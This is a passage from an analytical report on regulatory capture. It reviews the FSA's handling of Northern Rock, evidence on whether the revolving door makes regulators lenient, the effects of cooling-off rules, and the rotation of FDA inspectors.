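About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel placed Northern Rock under its lightest form of supervision and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors later examined how it had supervised the bank from January 2005. Their main findings, according to 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008), were that supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough about the weakness of its business model, their managers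 had not checked the quality of their work, and too few people were assigned to the bank. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that supervisors kept no record of key meetings.

Thin staffing is therefore a much better explanation at the FSA than at the OTS. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock had been unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome, as Langton reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (2008).

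Light supervision was also close to declared government policy. The law that gave the FSA its powers required it to consider the competitive position of British finance. In May 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech that respectable companies saw the FSA as a serious obstacle to efficient business. That November Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised employers a style of regulation even lighter than a "light touch". FSA staff almost certainly understood from these speeches that the government wanted light supervision, although neither speech included instructions on how to treat Northern Rock.

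The FSA also seems to have believed in the policy. Even after the failure, its board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation and repeated that a company's directors and managers are mainly responsible for it, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision*. That points to a sincere policy of light regulation more than to capture. However, the FSA was supposed to concentrate on the riskiest companies, so even by its own standard it was wrong to choose the lightest regime for a fast-growing bank with fragile funding.

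The published findings contain no evidence that Northern Rock won this treatment through pressure or job offers. But internal auditors studying a single bank could easily miss an outlook that the whole agency shared with the industry. The FSA's case is best described as neglect with political encouragement. Capture is possible but unproven.

### How old were they when it happened?

| | OTS | New York Fed | FSA |
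|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions first shifted | 2005 or 2006, possibly by 2001 | Before the crisis, date unknown | Early 2006, for Northern Rock |
| Insiders documented it | 2006 to 2007 | 2009 | Between October 2007 and March 2008 |
| The public learned of it | 2008 | September 2014, for most people | September 2007 to March 2008 |

The OTS's decisions had clearly shifted about 16 or 17 years after its founding, and the public found out after 19. A possible earlier sign comes from Superior Bank, which failed in 2001. Reich, then at the FDIC, recalled that the OTS's Chicago office at first refused the FDIC's request to examine the bank jointly. One refusal is weak evidence, but it suggests that the OTS was resisting outside scrutiny within 12 years of its founding. The FSA took about four years to lose independence, if its decision on Northern Rock counts as a loss at all. For the New York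 Fed, the dates show only when somebody wrote the problem down.

In 2006 these supervisory bodies had existed for roughly 4, 17 and 92 years, and all of them were probably too lenient. The housing boom explains this better than their ages do. Rising prices made risky loans look safe, let banks point to their profits and left the public with little reason to demand strictness. A supervisor might stay reasonably strict for decades and then weaken within two or three years during a boom, so the average time supervisors take to lose independence could be a poor guide to the danger in any particular year.

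Supervisors were still slow to act after the reforms that followed. Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and gave most of its work to the comptroller, but the clearest test was the Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed after a run on its deposits in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that examiners had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr put this down partly to a 2018 law that had led to looser rules for banks of its size, and partly to a policy change by the Federal Reserve's leaders that had made examiners less assertive. This looks more like political control than capture, although banks had lobbied for the law. Michelle Bowman, another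 Federal Reserve governor, objected that a single governor had overseen the review and called for an independent review. She took over Barr's post in 2025 and told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork.

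## Does the prospect of an industry job make regulators lenient?

Officials moved between regulators and industry in most of the histories above. Retired METI officials took jobs at Japanese power companies, and a former FAA inspector handled Southwest's dealings with the agency. But none of those histories proves that the hope of a job changed a regulator's decision.

The prospect of an industry job appears to have influenced at least one official elsewhere in government. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, received nine months in jail for inflating the price of a fleet of leased Boeing 767s to $23.5 billion before she went to work for Boeing. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites her case and traces the careers of people in top positions at 12,869 American companies from 2000 to 2018. On average, just over half of the companies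 had at least one former official of a federal executive agency in such a position, and 18% had one who had joined within two years of leaving government. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per financial firm rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015.

### Two predictions

A common worry is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them, which they can do without an explicit agreement. As Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) point out in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, an official may simply avoid annoying someone they will soon need a favour from.

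Other economists predict that the prospect of an industry job makes regulators stricter. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) trace this idea to two models from 1995. In Che's model, officials can spend their time in government building technical expertise or making connections inside the agency. If companies want the expertise, the prospect of a job encourages officials to enforce the rules more strictly, because doing so builds that expertise. In Salant's model, tough enforcement also shows employers how capable an official is.

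This kind of strictness wouldn't always serve the public. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) note in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that officials may come to favour complicated rules because companies pay more for people who understand them.

The two theories predict different patterns in the data.

| | If officials seek favour | If officials show skill |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who leave for industry, compared with those who stay | More lenient | Stricter |
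| Treatment of the later employer, compared with other companies | More lenient | No different |
| Moves to industry when enforcement is heavy | Fewer | More |
| When the hiring company benefits | Before the move | After the move, if at all |

The same official can fit both theories. Suppose inspectors usually penalise 30% of the violations they find, but one ambitious inspector penalises 40% at nine companies and only 20% at a tenth, where the inspector hopes to work. If every company has the same number of violations, this inspector's overall rate is 38%. A researcher who compared inspectors' overall rates would call this one strict. To notice the favour, the researcher would have to compare the inspector's rates at each company.

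### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann matched about a million patent applications with the examiners who decided them and the firms those examiners later joined. Nearly all of those firms were law firms that file applications for inventors, so an examiner who wanted a job had a reason to please the law firm, whatever company had made the invention. The examiner and the law firm know each other's names because the cover sheet on the office's letters prominently displays both.

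Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to law firms that later hired them than to other law firms. The lower figure adjusts for differences between firms and compares each examiner's decisions on the future employer with that examiner's other decisions, so the gap can't be due simply to generous examiners or good law firms. Examiners also couldn't choose easy applications from firms they liked, because the patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards.

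Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points for the employer itself. This makes sense if they wanted to work in a particular place and didn't know which firm there would have an opening. If they had instead approved more of a firm's work because they admired it, and later applied for a job there for the same reason, the leniency should have stopped at that firm. The gap in favour of the future employer was also larger when jobs were plentiful, averaging 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in years of weak growth.

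Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where examiners went to college, since people often take jobs near their old colleges. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their colleges, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The examiners chose their colleges before they read any applications, so admiration for a firm's applications can't explain this pattern.

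These results fit favour-seeking much better than honest admiration. The examiners who left may have been good at their jobs but relaxed their standards where they had something to gain, like the inspector in the example above. Across all their decisions, the patents they granted received 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents.

Credit-rating analysts show a similar pattern, although they work for private companies. Emery and Faccio summarise a study by Elisabeth Kempf of 245 analysts at Moody's. Investment banks were generally more likely to hire accurate analysts, but being lenient toward a particular bank raised an analyst's chance of being hired there. Emery and Faccio also describe Tenekedjieva's work on US state insurance commissioners. Between 2000 and 2018, 38% of commissioners went to work in the insurance industry after their terms, and those who did had been more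 lenient beforehand.

In Germany, the panel that enforced accounting standards let its senior members sit on the boards of listed companies while in office. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* (Heese, 2022) found that companies were less likely to face enforcement after appointing one of them. Better accounts don't explain this, because the companies' auditors became more likely to express reservations and the statistical signs of manipulation increased. This is only indirect evidence about future jobs, because a board seat that a regulator already holds is a stronger inducement than a job that may never come.

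### Officials who were strict before they left

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, behaved very differently from patent examiners. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether they referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

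Lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm three-quarters of the way up the range of specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages.

This need not contradict the patent results, because the two kinds of law firm have different incentives. A firm that files patent applications gains whenever an examiner grants one, whereas a firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when a government lawyer is hard on another firm's client, and may even get more business from a tough SEC. Such a firm also has clear reason to hire someone who knows how the SEC builds a strong case.

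There were also some signs of leniency. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or when their new firms already employed many former SEC staff.

The study's larger gap is that it covers only cases the SEC filed. The safest way to do a company a favour is never to charge it, and the SEC doesn't publish data on companies it investigates but doesn't charge. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a related objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to get around the problem by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped, and found no sign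 that lawyers softened the charges instead. That offers some reassurance about prominent cases but reveals little about obscure ones. Cox and Thomas still called the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive in *Revolving Elites* in 2019.

The evidence from banking also suggests that the prospect of an industry job makes regulators stricter, but less firmly. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More people left for industry when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if banks preferred to hire lenient regulators. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that state supervisors who gave harsher ratings lost more staff to the private sector. However, banks under heavy enforcement need people who understand it, and they might hire a regulator's staff whether or not those people had been strict.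 Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "naïve to some extent".

Their data also show that the revolving door can weaken an agency without making anyone lenient. About 88% of the people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who joined two decades later did. The best-educated staff left soonest. If experience makes regulators harder to fool, as the utility studies suggest, this turnover weakens supervision.

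Some of the oldest evidence comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. According to a draft by Emery and Faccio (2021), Cohen (1986) found that commissioners whom the industry later hired had been less supportive of it than their colleagues. But Lucca and colleagues cite Cohen as also finding that commissioners who went to work in the industry shifted their votes toward it in their last year in office. A commissioner may build a reputation for toughness over several years, then become more accommodating when looking for work. The last-year result is better evidence on job-seeking because it compares commissioners with their own earlier behaviour.

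### What companies gain

If companies repay favours with jobs, they should benefit before the official joins them. Emery and Faccio tested this with government contracts. In the year before a company hired someone who had recently left an agency, its chance of winning a contract from that agency was already 75% higher than it had been three or more years before the move. In each year after the hire, the chance was 74 to 87% higher than in that same earlier period.

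They conclude that companies mostly hire former officials for their knowledge. A company that has just won a contract may recruit an official to help carry it out. The early gains were also no larger where officials had more power or more reason to look for work. This explanation is plausible, but the early gains were almost as big as the later ones, so the contracts don't rule out favours. The later gains also cost the government money. After hiring a former official, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and they obtained price increases that were 24% larger.

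Earlier drafts of the same paper reached different conclusions. In the 2021 version, which covered far more companies, renegotiation became less common after a company hired an official. That version also examined fines, which the published version does not. Fines were unusually frequent around the time officials moved, as the theory of strictness predicts, but unusually rare before moves that followed presidential elections. Many senior officials expect to lose their posts after an election, so they have more reason to please employers before one. In another draft, fines fell after companies hired former officials, but only at companies that Emery and Faccio judged more prone to cheat. The paper is good evidence of how common the revolving door is, but it is weak evidence about leniency because its results depend so much on the version.

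Investors seem to value former regulators. When financial firms announced that they had hired one, their share prices rose that day by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry, and by 0.8% for the most senior posts. Investors might expect favours or better management. Shive and Forster think better management is the likelier explanation, because after the hire the firms borrowed less and their share prices became less volatile. They found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or the two years after the hire. However, they could see only the enforcement that regulators made public, so they conclude only that any exchange of favours was not flagrant.

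### Favours, matching and selection

Nearly all of this research starts with people who took industry jobs and looks back at their decisions as officials. If an official approved many of a company's applications and then joined it, the official may have been lenient to get the job. But the official may have approved the applications and wanted to work there because they thought well of the company. Or the company may have chosen, from the officials it dealt with, one who already shared its views. The data would look the same in all three cases, but the prospect of a job changed the official's decisions only in the first.

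Tough enforcement by lawyers who later left the SEC is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Talented lawyers may win bigger cases and get better job offers even if the prospect of those offers didn't make them try harder. deHaan and colleagues controlled for the lawyers' law schools and experience and got the same results. They also argue that if talent were the whole explanation, all the best lawyers who left should have been tough, not only those who joined specialist firms. The explanation may not matter much to the public, since the SEC got tough enforcement from these lawyers either way.

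Comparing officials who leave for industry with those who stay can also miss leniency, because some who stay may have gone easy on a company in the hope of a job offer that never came. If everyone at an agency were lenient for this reason, the two groups would look alike and the comparison would show no effect.

In *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) asked inspectors of Australian nursing homes whether they hoped for a job in the industry. Those who did identified with the industry more and sympathised more with homes that struggled to meet the standards. Hoping for an industry job did not predict a lack of toughness, which the study measured separately. The study measured attitudes rather than decisions, and inspectors who already liked the industry would be more likely to want to join it.

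A better approach is to find something that changes officials' job prospects but is unrelated to their opinion of a company. The hiring booms and college locations in the patent study come closest to this. Another study, which uses a salary threshold in federal ethics rules, appears in the next section with the evidence on cooling-off rules.

### Officials who come from industry

An official who used to work for a company may still trust its people or share their outlook, even if the official has nothing to gain from it. The early evidence from the FCC also conflicts on this point. Gormley (1979) found that appointing commissioners from broadcasting made decisions in the industry's favour more likely, but Cohen later found that commissioners' backgrounds mattered little. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and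 those who had not.

But these studies mostly compared officials' general records, which can hide favouritism toward one company. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva looked at specific relationships in *Conflicted Regulators*, a study of more than 250 accountants who review companies' financial statements for the SEC. Most had worked at one of the four largest accounting firms. A review team that included a former employee of the company's auditor was about 30% less likely to catch an error that the company later had to correct. These teams also asked fewer accounting questions and accepted companies' answers more readily.

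The effect weakened over time, and it was smaller for reviewers who had worked elsewhere between leaving the accounting firm and joining the SEC. Toynbee stresses in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the effect appears even when a reviewer has no financial stake in the result. That looks more like Kwak's cultural capture than an exchange of favours. The reviewers may have trusted work done the way they had been taught. Makkai and Braithwaite likewise found that inspectors who had been senior managers in the nursing-home industry tended to be less tough.

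Officials who expect to return to their old employer are influenced by both their past job and the prospect of a future one. Toynbee cites a 2021 New York Times report about tax lawyers who left large accounting firms for the US Treasury, drafted rules that benefited the firms' clients, and then returned to the firms and were promoted. The employees whom Japanese power companies lend to the Nuclear Regulation Authority are in a similar position.

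### When leniency is most likely

Officials may be more lenient when they have few possible employers, because a single strict decision could close off much of their job market and each company can more easily become known for rewarding officials who favor it. None of these studies tests this directly. The patent examiners were lenient even though they had hundreds of law firms to choose from, but mostly toward firms in places where they wanted to live. Leniency probably depends on the number of employers an official would seriously consider.

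A large pay gap gives regulators more reason to please a future employer. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. Private law firms also pay more than the SEC, yet the SEC's departing lawyers were strict. Higher pay therefore seems to strengthen whatever behaviour the employer rewards, and it encourages leniency mainly when the employer profits directly from lenient decisions.

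Officials also need enough discretion to favor a prospective employer. Patent examiners largely decide alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". An official who applies a fixed formula, as in Martimort's model, has much less room to do favors.

Regulators can be lenient at the least risk to themselves when outsiders can't easily check their decisions. A weak patent may do no visible harm for years, and even then it is hard to prove that the examiner should have refused it. An SEC lawyer's court filings are public, so a judge, a journalist or a rival lawyer can see if the charges look weak. The SEC's decisions not to bring a case are much harder to check, and researchers haven't been able to study them.

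These conditions matter most when companies are hiring. The patent examiners' leniency roughly doubled in years of strong job growth, and more bank regulators left for industry during booms.

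## Do cooling-off rules keep regulators independent?

Cooling-off rules limit what former officials may do for industry for a set time after they leave. The rules are meant to make industry jobs harder to take or less valuable to the employer, because the prospect of such a job might make officials lenient. Researchers have measured how several of these rules affected officials' pay, decisions and length of service.

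### What the American rule forbids

The main federal rule is Section 207 of the US criminal code. For one year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf to influence it, and they may not represent or advise foreign entities. Offenders face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they broke the rule wilfully. Officials count as senior if their base salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021).

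*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a lawyer who leaves the SEC for a firm that defends clients against it. For a year, the lawyer may not write to SEC staff, attend meetings with them or send comments on a proposed rule. But the lawyer may advise the firm's clients behind the scenes, help colleagues prepare for those meetings, and talk to Congress or other agencies about SEC business. The firm can therefore use the lawyer's knowledge immediately and has to wait only for the lawyer's access to former colleagues.

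Other parts of Section 207 apply at every salary. Former officials may never contact the agency about a matter they worked on personally, and must wait two years if the matter was only under their responsibility in their last year. These rules do not stop them from joining a company they regulated. The one-year ban also excludes most of the workforce, since only 2.2% of federal salaries reach the threshold. Most of the patent examiners who favoured their future employers earned far too little to be covered.

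### What a cluster of salaries reveals

The salary threshold let Kalmenovitz and colleagues study officials who were still in government, not only those who had left. An official whose pay rises from $172,000 to $173,000 gains $1,000 a year but becomes subject to the ban. Someone who hopes to represent companies before the agency might therefore refuse the raise, while someone who plans to stay in government has no reason to. If many officials refuse, salaries will cluster just below the threshold, with few just above it.

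The researchers sorted about 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021 into $1,000 bands for each agency. They fitted a smooth curve to each agency's salaries, leaving out the area around the threshold, to estimate what the pattern would have been without the rule. The width of the gap above the threshold indicates how much pay officials would give up to avoid the ban, and the difference between the predicted and actual number of people in the gap indicates how many did so. If the curve predicts 100 people in the gap and only 50 are there, half responded.

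The study's model also shows what should make the gap wider. In its simplest form,

Δ*w*/*w* = *λθτ*/(*r* − *μ*).

Here *w* is the threshold salary and Δ*w* is the pay an official would give up to stay under it. The yearly chance of an outside job offer is *λ*, the attractiveness of private pay relative to government pay is *θ*, and the share of private earnings lost to the ban is *τ*. The official discounts future income at a rate *r*, and pay grows at a rate *μ*. With invented values of 5% for *λ*, 1.2 for *θ*, 4% for *τ* and 6% for *r* − *μ*, the official would give up 4% of salary, or about $6,900 at the 2021 threshold. A stricter ban gives officials a stronger reason to avoid it, since doubling its length doubles *τ* and therefore the pay they would give up.

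Salaries clustered below the threshold at 33 of the 166 agencies in the study, including the SEC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They did not cluster there at the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. The 33 agencies tended to have more freedom to write rules and file lawsuits, and the industries that lobbied them paid better.

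On average, 49% of staff at these agencies whose pay would otherwise have put them just over the threshold stayed below it, giving up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. Most federal employees never get near the threshold. Even at the 33 agencies, only 4.3% of the employees whom the researchers could track were ever within $5,000 below it.

Salaries also cluster at the top of each government pay grade, but the method accounts for this, and the threshold did not coincide with the top of any grade. When the researchers repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found clusters at only two agencies. The most convincing check comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt from the one-year ban until April 2014. A cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended.

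Over their careers, the people in the clusters received nearly 30% more promotions than comparable colleagues, so weak performance doesn't explain the clustering. Their promotions slowed as they approached the line. They were also more likely to leave the government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists.

Congressional staff have described the same calculation in interviews. A 2007 law tightened enforcement of a one-year contact ban on staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500 from 2009. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined the pay of all full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that salaries began to cluster below the threshold after the law took effect. One senior staffer recalled a colleague who turned down a raise and told their employer, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban."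 Chiefs of staff often set salaries, so some could keep their own pay below the threshold without asking anybody.

Staff whose pay moved below the threshold for the ban were about two percentage points more likely to go straight into lobbying, when the average rate was 1.5% a year. They also brought in more revenue in their first year as lobbyists than former colleagues who were subject to the ban.

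Clustering is good evidence that officials want to be free to deal with their old colleagues on a new employer's behalf, because they give up money for that freedom. It does not show that they do their present jobs any differently. An official who plans to leave can still be strict, as many of the SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had been.

### Did the ban make SEC lawyers stricter?

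Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested whether SEC enforcement lawyers changed their behaviour when the agency's exemption ended. They studied 609 lawyers between 2010 and 2017, in years when the lawyers' pay was within $5,000 of the threshold. Before 2014, lawyers just above and just below the threshold brought similar numbers of cases. Once the ban applied, those above it brought more. They also led more litigation teams, asked more often for a freeze on defendants' assets, and filed more fraud cases and more contested cases.

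If lawyers became stricter when an industry job was worth less to them, the prospect of such a job had presumably made them more lenient. The test also includes the number of cases each lawyer brought, so it can detect whether lawyers were lenient by not filing cases, which earlier work on departing SEC lawyers could not.

But lawyers could avoid the ban by keeping their salaries below the threshold. About 36% of the annual records were above it before the change and only 6% afterwards, which leaves roughly 55 records of lawyers who were subject to the ban. Nearly all their colleagues in the same salary range avoided the higher pay, so the lawyers who accepted it may have been the most committed to enforcement and might have brought more cases anyway. The gap could also have widened partly because lawyers below the threshold did less. The result is suggestive, but a rule that lawyers couldn't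 avoid would have been a much better test.

The researchers also compared whole agencies. Those with clusters had 15% fewer paperwork regulations than the others, and companies needed less time to comply with their regulations. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because the two groups of agencies differ in many other ways and a regulator can be strict without demanding many forms.

### How much would a longer ban help?

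Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the effect of other policies using a model in which leniency raises an official's future private pay but might be discovered. In the October 2023 version of the study, they estimated that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7% and that supply by about 0.2%.

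Several summaries of the study give different figures because they describe earlier drafts. For example, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) reports on a conference talk from April of that year, and another draft followed in July.

| | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with clusters | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Staff who responded | 32% | 31% | 49% |
| Pay given up, as a share of salary | 5% | 15% | 7.4% |
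| Fewer regulations at these agencies | 51% | 51% | 15% |
| Rise in leniency if the ban were abolished | almost 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The estimated benefit of doubling the ban also shrank, from 2% in the April summary and 2.7% in an early abstract to 0.5% in the October version. That version also added the test on SEC lawyers, which is the study's best evidence about behaviour. The October figures seem to be the current ones, since *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) repeats the 49% and 7.4% and lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*. Nearly all the estimates differ in size between drafts, but in every draft, changing the length of the ban alters leniency by less than 3%.

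The effect is small partly because officials can avoid the ban and partly because a year is a small part of a career. In the model, people start work at 23 and retire at 65. Someone who leaves the government after 15 years has 27 working years left, and would lose at most 3.7% of that time to a one-year ban or 7.4% to a two-year ban. Most of the reward for pleasing a future employer remains. The true loss is probably smaller, since former officials can work behind the scenes during the ban.

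Better monitoring looks far more effective in the model. In a summary for ProMarket, Kalmenovitz and colleagues reported that if lenient officials were twice as likely to be caught and reprimanded, leniency would fall by 50% and the supply of staff by 4.1%. However, the 50% comes largely from how they wrote the model. Suppose each unit of leniency adds *b* to an official's expected career earnings, and leniency of *l* carries an expected cost of ½*γl*². The official's best choice is *l* = *b*/*γ*. Doubling the chance of being caught doubles *γ*, which halves leniency whatever the payroll data show. The comparison reasonably suggests that catching leniency reduces it more than delaying its reward does, but it doesn't measure how much more.

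The staffing figures also depend on the assumption that a 1% fall in expected lifetime earnings reduces the supply of staff by 0.25%. They measure the number of staff but not any change in their quality.

### Four years of cheaper electricity

American states adopted revolving-door laws at different times, so researchers can compare regulated prices before and after. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) makes this comparison for electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. Most of the laws applied to large parts of a state's workforce and rarely mentioned utility commissioners, so legislators probably didn't pass them because of electricity prices.

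The laws had no clear effect on any price when averaged over all the years after they passed. Industrial customers paid 5 to 9% less in each of the first four years, but the difference was no longer statistically significant from the fifth year on. Households and commercial customers saw no significant change at any point, though households paid about 4.6% less in states that elected their commissioners.

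The laws themselves may have lowered prices by less than 5 to 9%. Industrial prices in these states were already about 3 to 4% lower in the five years before a law passed, although that difference wasn't significant either. Compared with the year before adoption, the reduction was only about one percentage point in the first year and five in the fourth. By the fifth year, prices relative to other states were roughly back to their pre-law level.

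Law and Long suggest two reasons why the effect faded. The first is that utilities have thin margins, so commissioners must eventually let them pass on rising costs, and costs were rising faster in the states that adopted these laws. In that case, the return of higher prices is weak evidence about the commissioners' independence. The second is that utilities may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as lobbying or campaign contributions. If so, they took about four years to adapt to the rule. The data can't separate these explanations, so four years is only a tentative estimate of how long such a rule works.

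The gains also went to large industrial customers, which are organised and so best placed to lobby for them. Law and Long point out that the laws may not have stopped these customers from hiring former commissioners. A rule that weakens one industry's influence may simply strengthen another's.

Evidence from municipal bonds, which local governments issue to borrow money, is more encouraging. Some states restricted the jobs that officials involved in issuing these bonds could take after leaving government. A 2025 study by Brancaccio and Kang found that the bonds then became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence over their design.

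### Who still wants the job?

Restrictions on later work make public jobs less attractive. Law and Long traced 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whose state barred them from working on their previous cases had served about 3.2 years less than the others, against an average of 6.6 years. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. A 2011 paper by Law and Long also found that state commissioners served for less time and had less expertise in states with revolving-door laws.

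Fremeth and Holburn found that experienced commissioners were more willing to cut rates. If commissioners leave three years earlier, the average experience of those in office falls by perhaps a year and a half. On the study's estimates, this would lower a utility's yearly chance of a rate cut from about 5% to 4%. A rule meant to make commissioners tougher on utilities could therefore lose part of its benefit by leaving them less experienced.

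The evidence on commissioners is thin, however. It compares different states instead of the same state before and after a law, so commissioners in states with these rules may have had shorter tenures for other reasons. The paper also describes the restriction in two ways, as a ban on working on previous cases and as a ban on working for regulated utilities. If both descriptions refer to the same rule, it applied to only about 11 of the 97 commissioners.

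The data on elected politicians are much better. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues studied state legislatures from 1968 to 2022, using the dates on which 40 states restricted lobbying by former legislators. Because of these laws, the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%.

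The laws also discouraged people from running for office. The average number of new candidates fell by 0.14, from 0.92, and the chance that a candidate stood unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points, from 31%. Independents and moderates were the most likely to stay away, which makes sense if people with strong political convictions care less about what they can earn after leaving office. Fisman and colleagues expected the laws to deter able candidates too, but their results on education were mixed.

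Under cooling-off rules, sitting legislators became more likely to seek re-election, whereas the utility commissioners served for less time. Legislators have less reason to leave if they can't lobby immediately. The commissioners may leave sooner because each extra case adds to the matters they can't work on afterwards.

Technical agencies hire their staff, so the figures for election candidates don't apply directly, but a ban might affect who joins in a similar way. People who join despite a ban may care more about the agency's purpose and less about industry pay, which would help its independence. They may also be the people industry least wants to hire.

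### Writing a better rule

A salary threshold is easy to administer but also easy to avoid, because officials and their managers have some control over pay. A rule based on an official's duties would be harder to avoid. It could, for example, cover everyone who had examined a company in the previous two years, whatever they earned. Kalmenovitz and colleagues mention another option, tightening the restrictions gradually as pay rises, so that no single raise makes them much stricter.

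Contact bans, like the FAA's for former inspectors, work best against problems that arise after an official leaves. They do little to prevent leniency while the official is still in the job if the company mainly wants the official's knowledge, which it can use from the first day of employment. A ban on joining the company at all removes more of the motive for leniency, but it places a greater burden on the official and, as with Japan's no-return rule, can make it harder for the regulator to recruit.

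The length of an employment ban also matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports on 495 former officials among the directors and executives of America's 500 largest listed companies. Just over a third had joined within two years of leaving government, so a two-year ban would not have delayed most of these appointments, though some of the officials who joined later may have held other industry jobs in between. Officials from Congress and the Federal Reserve generally joined sooner than those from the SEC, which supports the article's argument for different rules for different agencies.

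Cooling-off rules will hurt recruitment most where job offers are frequent and the pay gap is large, which is also where officials have the most reason to avoid a ban. The estimated loss of 0.13% of staff from a two-year contact ban is an average over many large agencies. It would be a poor guide for a small technical body whose staff could double their pay by leaving, especially if the body banned them from taking industry jobs rather than just restricting contact. In a fast-moving field, specialists who had to stay out of the industry for two years would lose some of their skills. Banning them only from the companies they had examined would do them less harm, but in an industry with only a handful of companies, it could still rule out most of the employers they would consider.

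## Does rotating inspectors keep them strict?

Rotation limits how long the same people oversee the same company. Unlike cooling-off rules, which take effect after officials leave, it applies while they are still in the job. The term covers three quite different practices. An agency can move individual inspectors from site to site, two agencies can take turns examining one company, or the law can require a company to change the partner or firm that audits its accounts.

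### Inspectors who return to the same plant

The best evidence on individual inspectors comes from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device factories. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) compared 4,767 FDA inspections with 2,863 product recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. They estimated how the risk of a recall changed with the number of times the same inspector had visited a plant.

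The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, regardless of what the inspection found. Inspection results from a first visit reliably predicted later recalls, but they stopped doing so as the investigator got to know the plant.

Earlier researchers had mostly counted violations, but an investigator may find fewer violations because the plant has improved, as Ball points out in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. Recalls are harder to manipulate. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill counted violations in nearly 17,000 private factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer at factories they had audited before. If returning inspectors reported fewer violations because plants had improved, recalls should have fallen too, though the two studies cover different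 industries.

Siemsen suggests in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that familiarity may allow the plant to relax its standards. A plant could also learn what a particular investigator checks and neglect the rest. Either could happen without the investigator becoming lenient, and a new investigator would help with all three problems.

The 57% figure is much less certain than the 21%, because Ball and colleagues' appendix reports 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. Plants visited three times by the same investigator may also have differed from other plants in ways that affected recalls.

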